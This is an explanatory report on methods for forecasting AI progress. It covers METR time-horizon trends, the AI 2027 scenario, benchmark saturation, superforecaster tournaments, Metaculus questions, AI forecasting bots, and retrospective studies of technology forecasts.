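Two years of data are nearly as good as ten for forecasting two years ahead, but much worse for forecasting ten years ahead. This favours using the longest record available, but the 60-minute example shows when that advice fails. The formula assumes a constant underlying rate. If the rate has changed, the older data describes a rate that no longer applies.

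### Recognising a change of trend

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before. The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models and the growth of reinforcement learning, but timing alone can't show what caused the acceleration.

Epoch's analysis used data up to December 2025, twenty months after the change it identified. Some delay is unavoidable because a new trend is hard to distinguish from one unusually good model at first. If the index had been rising by 8 points a year and switched to 15, the two trends would differ by less than 2 points after three months, which one such model could explain. After a year they would differ by 7 points, which would be much harder to attribute to a single model. Forecasters who wait for certainty will use the wrong rate for a year or more, but if they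 react to every good model they will see many changes that aren't real.

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic, which had given it access to unreleased models. METR estimated that the models' scores on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Thomas gives the confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

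In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out.

At OpenAI the change looks much smaller. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index. Epoch estimates 14 points a year for the industry's best models since late 2024. Anthropic started behind, as Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, so some of its acceleration was catching up. A company that is catching up can double its rate of progress without changing the trend for the industry's best models.

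Critics also question METR's explanation. *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports complaints that Anthropic made METR redact much of the evidence, and that the company's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR had considered growth in training compute and rejected it as the main cause, but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning. The study is good evidence that something changed at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that the cause will persist.

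### From a trend to a date

To turn a time horizon into a date for a milestone, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon the milestone requires and how fast horizons will grow. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In their scenario, a leading company has an AI that outperforms its best programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario details a fast but plausible course of events, and Kokotajlo's own median date at the time was 2028.

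The forecast behind the scenario assumed that AI would speed up AI research, and gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the last. The second assumption shortens the forecast more than one might expect. Going from a horizon of 15 minutes to one of 2,000 hours, or about one working year, takes 13 doublings. If every doubling takes four months, the total is 52 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 15 percent less time than the one before, the total is 23 months.

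In June 2025 the blogger titotal objected that a curve of this kind reaches an infinite horizon on a fixed date, after 27 months in the example, almost regardless of where it starts. A starting horizon 1,000 times shorter, about one second, would delay the 2,000-hour mark by less than three months on the accelerating curve, compared with 40 months on the steady one. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doublings get shorter, and very little on the data on current models.

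There is still an argument for assuming that doublings will get shorter. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills to manage a two-month one, and an AI that could do anything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. But METR found that a plain exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than the accelerating curve it tried. The argument therefore relied more on reasoning about the future than on the measured trend.

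Early results seemed to count against *AI 2027*. In an August 2025 discussion of GPT-5 (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), one reader noted that the scenario's accelerating curve reached four-hour tasks at 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, while GPT-5 managed 25 minutes, and called this strong evidence against the curve. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the events the scenario places in March 2027 would happen in about March 2028.

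But by Naam's account, Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of four hours at 80 percent reliability in early 2026, only a few months behind the curve that had looked refuted in August. Zvi puts the acceleration METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That comparison is looser, because the scenario predicted how much AI would speed up work on algorithms, while METR measured how fast test scores rose for any reason.

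The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates in both directions. In December 2025 it released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the team expected less help from AI along the way. In April 2026 the team estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months and moved its dates earlier. By August it was also using revenue to make its forecasts.

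Its forecasts still rely heavily on METR's measurements. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team called them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". That may be right, but any systematic error in METR's tasks carries over into the forecast dates.

### Flawed tests and tests that run out

*AI 2027* also predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. A commenter in tdo's discussion reported that the best models had reached 75 percent in August 2025, when the scenario's forecast was 85. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer could have scored only about 84 percent without guessing what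 the faulty tests required. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a score above 84 percent might reflect memory as much as skill.

METR ran short of difficult tasks. In January 2026, it doubled the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours, but only to 31, and it had timed humans on just five of them. METR (2026) acknowledged that by February even the expanded set was nearly saturated.

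With so few long tasks, small choices have large effects on the estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of them. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) When METR instead counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimate also fell, to 9 hours. A few careless mistakes on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it reached 50 percent at a much longer task length.

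Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing three professionals on each of 20 month-long projects would take 60 months of paid work, and some attempts would fail. METR still added much longer tasks for the update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

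A similar forecast failed even sooner. *Think Fast* measured horizons for problems that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, months after the data ended. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything on the test.

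### Test tasks and real work

Forecasts based on test tasks have mostly underestimated later test results, but they may overestimate how well AI does real work. Naam compares the benchmark trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He estimates that their systems succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on capability scores and METR's trend were 33 and 41 times higher. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because an expert who knows a project works faster than a newcomer.

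If the gap stays at 33-fold, it amounts to five doublings, or about a year and a half at METR's latest rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

OpenAI's published success rates show how this can happen. The horizons in the last two rows come from fitting METR's formula through the middle of each of the two ranges of task length.

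| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The odds of success roughly tripled for both lengths of task. The implied 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. A curve fitted to two points is weak evidence, and the 80 percent figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the results suggest that AI can be getting much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. The improvement will matter more to a company that checks every result, and the unreliability to one that wants to stop checking.

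OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given AI different tasks as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work of the same length, the success rates understate progress. The rates also vary by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Tasks that need judgment could widen the gap. Developers use reinforcement learning mostly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and METR's original tasks were also of this kind. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like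 these tasks than like fixing a bug, so using the coding trend to predict when research will be automated means assuming that models' judgment will catch up with their coding.

### Limits on power, chips and data

At some point the supply of electricity, chips, money or training data will grow more slowly, and the exponential trend will flatten into an S-curve.

METR's measurements can't show when growth in time horizons will slow. METR says it has seen no evidence of slowing, but a slowdown couldn't be detected at first. If horizons were going to level off at 1,000 hours, a model that would have reached 40 hours on a pure exponential would reach 38.5. METR's uncertainty is many times larger than that difference, so a forecaster has to look for limits in construction schedules and budgets.

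Suppose horizons start at 40 hours in September 2026 and double every 3.6 months. Two years later they would be about 4,060 hours, or two working years. If a power shortage halved the rate of growth after the first year, they would reach 1,280 hours, or eight working months. Even with a severe slowdown, AI would make a great deal of progress by 2028. Over ten years, though, the same slowdown would matter far more than any error in today's measurements.

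## Forecasting tournaments

Extending a trend line doesn't account for events such as a shortage of turbines for power companies, but a person can read about the shortage and adjust the forecast. Forecasting tournaments collect such judgments as probabilities and score them, which shows over time whether each person's adjustments improve or worsen the forecasts.

### How a tournament works

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes a tournament as a contest in which people forecast many events repeatedly over a set period and an objective scoring rule determines the winners. The organisers have to write questions whose answers nobody can dispute afterwards. One question from summer 2026, reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the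 ship MV Hondius. A health ministry would rather know whether the outbreak will get worse, but judges could reasonably disagree about whether it had.

Participants can change their forecasts as news arrives, and many tournaments score every day that a question is open, so a good score reflects diligence as well as insight. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens. A forecaster who says 40 percent throughout gets an average Brier penalty of 0.36. Another says 40 percent for 60 days, reads a relevant report, says 90 percent for the other 40 days, and averages 0.22.

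Once enough questions have resolved, the organisers can rank the participants, put the best ones in teams and pool their forecasts. Taking the median is the simplest way to pool. Some organisers also push the pooled forecast towards 0 or 100 percent. One formula squares the odds, which turns 70 percent into 84 percent. They do this because if ten people each say 70 percent for a different reason, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than any of them. If all ten read the same article, they have only one reason between them, and the adjustment makes the forecast too confident.

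### The tournament that produced superforecasters

Philip Tetlock began collecting political forecasts from specialists in the 1980s. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) recounts that the experts struggled to outperform people from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates (how often such things had happened before) on changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators. According to the paper, reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and the study never showed that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

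In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a four-year tournament to find better forecasting methods. Five university-based teams submitted daily probabilities on several hundred questions in total, mostly about wars, elections, treaties and economies. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Its pooled forecasts were so much more accurate than the simple average of a separate control group's forecasts that IARPA dropped the other four teams after two years.

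The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to test what improved their forecasts. About an hour of training in probability made people roughly 10 percent more accurate over the following year. People who worked in teams also did better than those who worked alone.

After the first year, the project took the best 60 or so of about 2,800 volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. Their scores improved in the second year, whereas they would have fallen back to the average if the 60 had only been lucky. Some of the improvement probably came from having excellent teammates. About 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so most of them had real skill, though luck still decided some places.

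Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Pooling forecasts made both groups more accurate. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives pooled Brier scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters, a difference of 25 percent. It also warns that superforecasters are a small minority of people who had volunteered, and that tournament questions are much tidier than the problems organisations have.

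The bigger worry for anyone interested in AI is that very few of the volunteers' questions concerned a technology that was improving quickly. The skill they had shown was mostly in forecasting politics and economics over some months.

### Steinhardt's contests on AI benchmarks

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the skill carried over. In August 2021 he sponsored a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind, where people with good records predicted the best scores on several benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

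| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The best published score on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest opened. The forecasters expected the odds of a correct answer to double in a year, but the odds doubled nearly four times. Progress was slower than they expected, however, on a test of whether models can recognise deliberately altered images.

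The size of the MATH error depended on a few days' timing. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent, at the very end of June 2022. If Google had waited until July, the published record at the deadline would still have been 6.9 percent, and a forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked too optimistic. Because a single release can move a score this far, one deadline is a poor test of a forecaster, and the repeated contests are more informative.

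Sarma and colleagues report that Steinhardt's predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. Their forecasts ranged from benchmark scores in 2024 to the chance of human extinction by 2100.

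The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Then, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, superforecasters debated in groups with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members of the merged groups debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. In the last stage, groups read each other's arguments, and everyone could revise their forecasts one last time.

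The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward correct forecasts about that year, so in 2022 it rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say about the long-range questions and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The first incentive encourages accuracy only if careful people tend to converge on the truth.

Superforecasters and AI experts did not converge much after months of debate. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

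By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
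| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The median superforecaster expected an AI to win olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. On the olympiad question, the probabilities in the table give Brier penalties of 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. The logarithmic penalties are 3.77 and 2.45, compared with 0.69 for 50 percent. Both groups did badly, but the experts put almost four times as much probability on the right answer, which the logarithmic score rewards more than the Brier score does.

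Participants made these forecasts before ChatGPT existed and could not update them afterwards. Later information would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because even in 2025 prediction markets gave an AI less than a 20 percent chance of winning gold that year.

Superforecasters did worse on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, partly because superforecasters were closer on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

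| Climate technology in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable power, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But the typical participant did not beat forecasts of "no change" or trend extrapolation. Pooling everyone's forecasts improved accuracy, and there was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat "no change", but not that they beat trend extrapolation.

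"No change" was not a good guide to AI. On the olympiad question, it would have given AI no chance of gold and scored 1, the worst possible score. A trend rule had nothing to extrapolate on that question, because no AI had ever won a medal.

Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, but a weak connection could have gone undetected. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and worry about AI were 0.3, but skill accounted for only 30 percent of the variation in scores on these 38 questions. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.16, and with 169 people, chance alone can produce a correlation of 0.15.

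On one of the longer-range questions, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Making Bostrom the judge avoids the need to define AGI, but forecasters then had to predict his judgment as well as the progress of AI.

### Why good forecasters underestimated AI

The forecasters may have been unlucky. Events given a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, and the blog Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts regard the years since 2022 as a single failure that affected many linked questions. If the four outcomes in the tournament had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If whatever made olympiad gold possible also guaranteed the other three outcomes, the chances rise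 to 1 in 43 and 1 in 12. The second assumption is closer to the truth, because the same improvements in language models raised all four scores.

Moderately bad luck could explain the experts' record. The superforecasters' record would take worse luck to explain, and their low forecasts in Steinhardt's second year make chance a less likely explanation, although the scores they were forecasting came from the same wave of progress.

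Superforecasters may also have learned too much caution from their earlier successes. Suppose things stay as they are on 85 of every 100 questions in a political tournament. A forecaster who knows nothing else can give every proposed change a 15 percent chance and get an average Brier score of 0.13 (lower is better), about half that of someone who always says 50 percent. This habit works badly in a subject where large changes are normal, because a 15 percent forecast scores 0.72 each time the change happens.

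The climate questions support this explanation. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in hydrogen, carbon capture and AI, which made them more accurate about the first two and less accurate about AI. Ignorance about AI alone would not explain why their climate forecasts were less overoptimistic than the experts'.

Some forecasters' unfamiliarity with AI probably mattered too. Forecasters could more easily see that MATH scores might jump if they knew that nobody had yet trained a very large model on mathematical writing, and a machine learning researcher was more likely to know that than a forecaster from another field. But the AI experts in the 2022 tournament had such knowledge and still gave the outcomes an average probability of only 25 percent.

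Astral Codex Ten suggests that a style of forecasting that usually fails may work for AI. Superforecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it slightly. Since 2022, people who reasoned from one big idea, that more computing power reliably gives better models, would have done better on AI. But it would be easy to overgeneralize from that success. Big ideas also led people to expect robotaxis everywhere by 2020, and a forecaster who doubled every estimate of technological progress after 2022 would have done even worse on carbon capture.

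The evidence suggests that excessive caution and linked questions together explain the poor scores better than luck alone. Another few years of scores should help distinguish caution from bad luck, because forecasters who are habitually too cautious may keep scoring poorly after a run of bad luck should have ended.

### Metaculus's questions on general AI

Since 2020, Metaculus has asked its users when general AI will arrive, and anyone can see how the median date changes. The easier of its two questions is about "weakly general" AI. A single system has to pass a conversation test, solve 90 percent of a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and match the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It also has to learn to explore every room in the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The requirements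 for the harder question include a longer conversation test and a robot that can assemble a model car.

In early 2022, the median date for the easier question was in the early 2040s. It moved to around 2028 within a few months, as Google and its subsidiary DeepMind presented models that could explain jokes or perform hundreds of different tasks. The median for the harder question was around 2040 in late 2022 and moved to the early 2030s after GPT-4 came out. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for the easier question, with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder one, with about 1,900.

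The dates had therefore barely changed for more than three years. Forecasters could still have learned something in that time, because a forecast date should move later as time passes without the event. Suppose that in mid-2022 they gave weakly general AI an even chance of arriving by mid-2028, with the same chance each year if it hadn't already arrived. If their only news over the next four years was that it hadn't arrived, their date would have moved to mid-2032. For it to stay in 2028, they must have seen progress that they considered faster than expected.

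The median dates come from people who chose to follow these questions, and nobody can score them yet. Some of the conditions are also out of date. The easier question bases its conversation test on the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019, and AI companies have little reason to prepare a general model for a game from 1984. An AI could take over most office work while this question stayed open because nobody had run the tests. A hobbyist might also build a system that met all four conditions but could do hardly anyone's job.

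### AI systems as competitors

AI systems now enter forecasting tournaments. Most of them combine a language model such as Claude or ChatGPT with software that splits a question into parts, searches for news and averages several answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. Winning systems used more research sources than the others, averaging about 1.7 compared with 1.0.

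In each season of its FutureEval series, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The score is based on the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. If the professionals gave what happened a 60 percent probability, a bot score of minus 20 means the bots gave it about 49 percent.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
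|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The first five intervals come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The last is derived from the p-value of 0.935 in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. With that p-value, the scores of two equally good teams would almost always differ by more than 0.26 points by chance. The summer result is the closest so far, but the sample was less informative than the spring one. Either team could be several points better.

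The best individual forecasters were still professionals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored minus 12.08.

Even so, the bots caught up sooner than Metaculus expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. It based that projection on models tested with a standard prompt and without the special software the best bots use, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

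### The dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions for AI that Karger, Bastani and colleagues created. In early July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* declared that AI had reached the top level of forecasting. Later that month, the institute reported its own results more cautiously in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

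ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A computer generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgment about a single event. In July a system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

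The institute could not distinguish the overall accuracy of the best systems from that of superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. This doesn't show that they are equally accurate, particularly as the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

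Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. The company's *Not So Fast* argues that some "market" questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also objects that the institute hasn't ruled out copying. When ForecastBench shows an AI the current market price, the AI can repeat it, and the earlier model GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

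The company has a commercial interest, but an independent analysis supports the second complaint. *The copier line* calculates what a forecaster would score by repeating the price it saw. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than that, and none demonstrably scored better. A system that matches superforecasters by repeating a crowd's opinion is accurate but adds nothing to what the crowd knew, and it would have no price to repeat on a new question about AI.

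Betting results count somewhat against the charge of copying, because a bettor can't expect to profit by agreeing with the market price. According to the Hindustan Times, FutureSearch had gained 6 percent since June by betting $100,000 on Kalshi where its AI disagreed with the price. One developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result is much more impressive but also much more likely to be a selected case, since newspapers don't report on people who lose $35.

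In the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the systems of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup is a weaker test than it looks, because entrants collect points for staying close to the right answer over time, and many answer only a few questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3 percent. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so most of those entrants beat it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in Telling the Future by a writer who works with Preseen, compares Cup placings to exhibition results.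 The writer nonetheless thinks AI is now close to skilled human forecasters, mostly because it can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

### What the bots have yet to prove

Governments mostly need to know what will happen if they act, such as how likely a serious AI accident is by 2030 if the United States requires a licence for large training runs. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's staff expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test.

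A correct conditional forecast can still mislead people about cause and effect. For example, Congress might require licences only after an alarming accident, when further accidents may be more likely than usual. Forecasters would then be right to expect more accidents if Congress requires licences, even if licences prevent some. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test whether AI can tell causation from correlation. Unlike with a real country, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

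There is little evidence that AI forecasts its own progress better than people do. According to the same blog, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The blog counts this as another miss. OpenAI has since made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems, but a question that requires the prize to be awarded can't resolve positively so soon.

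Telling AI forecasters to be bolder doesn't seem to correct any caution they may have learned from the human record. Staff at the institute said that an AI asked to assume that AI will advance quickly raises all its estimates about AI without working out what that assumption implies for each question.

Long-range forecasts are equally untested. FutureSearch's system took five minutes to estimate a 7 percent chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040, and nobody will be able to score that estimate for years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, believes that human judgment is still better for forecasts that far ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

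## The methods compared on the same questions

Forecasts about older technologies can now be checked against what happened. They allow a fair comparison of methods when the forecasters predicted the same quantity from about the same date. For AI, most such comparisons cover less than two years.

### Energy costs and old technology forecasts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts with trend lines in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took six energy technologies with both expert forecasts and actual 2019 costs, and calculated what two simple rules would have predicted from various earlier years. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles.

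Suppose a solar panel costs $100, and its cost has been falling by 7 percent a year and by 20 percent with each doubling of production. Moore's law, which extrapolates the yearly decline, puts the cost ten years later at $48. Wright's law, which extrapolates the decline per doubling, gives $51 if production doubles three times in those ten years and $33 if it doubles five times. Wright's law can therefore account for a subsidy that raises production, but only if someone forecasts production correctly.

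Overall, the rules' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the rules' ranges contained the actual cost much more often. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the rules' ranges. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that other reviews have found the same overconfidence.

But every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. A trend line drawn before such a change will predict costs that are too high, and so will an expert who relies on past experience. Many AI forecasters also underestimated progress after it sped up in 2024.

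The advantage of trend lines over experts may not carry over so well to AI. Meng and colleagues already knew the 2019 costs when they ran their rules, while the experts had to forecast them in advance. Both rules are standard and much older than the study, though, which limits how much hindsight could have helped. Solar panel costs also have a long record, whereas an AI benchmark may be two years old. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that experts are often the only source for an emerging technology, because nobody has collected the data yet.

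One way around this is to ask experts about the technology and use a rule to make the forecast. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked specialists how complex a component's design was and how much it had to vary between customers. They then matched the answers to the rates at which the costs of similar technologies had fallen. The resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent for onshore wind and two kinds of solar power. Someone forecasting AI could similarly ask an engineer which parts of her job a computer can check automatically, instead of asking her for a date.

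Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, covered many more technologies. Their work grew out of a project for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts checked 310 old forecasts in the project's first round. For the 2012 extension, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them against later evidence.

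Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of each forecast, including the maturity of the technology and the type of publication. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

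They also found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to have happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Company leaders' predictions about AI fit this pattern. Amodei correctly predicted that AI would soon write most of the code at his own company, but he got the month wrong.

However, the expert forecasts and trend extrapolations in this study mostly covered different questions. An expert who predicts only things that already work in a laboratory will usually be right, and an analyst can extrapolate a trend only for a technology that has one. Part of the difference in their accuracy may therefore come from the questions. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found the methods of Fye and colleagues particularly transparent, but thought their study shared many of the limitations of other retrospectives. The defence project's analysts also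 tried to predict a forecast's accuracy from its attributes and couldn't, so knowing that a forecast is quantitative helps only a little in deciding whether to believe it.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the 421 sets of answers with the results. The respondents came mainly through X and a newsletter and were an unusual group. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less.

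Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. About a third did, and the last column shows how often the result fell within their range.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
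| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

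(Epoch raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 percent after publishing its analysis, so the 86 percent probably refers to the lower figure.)

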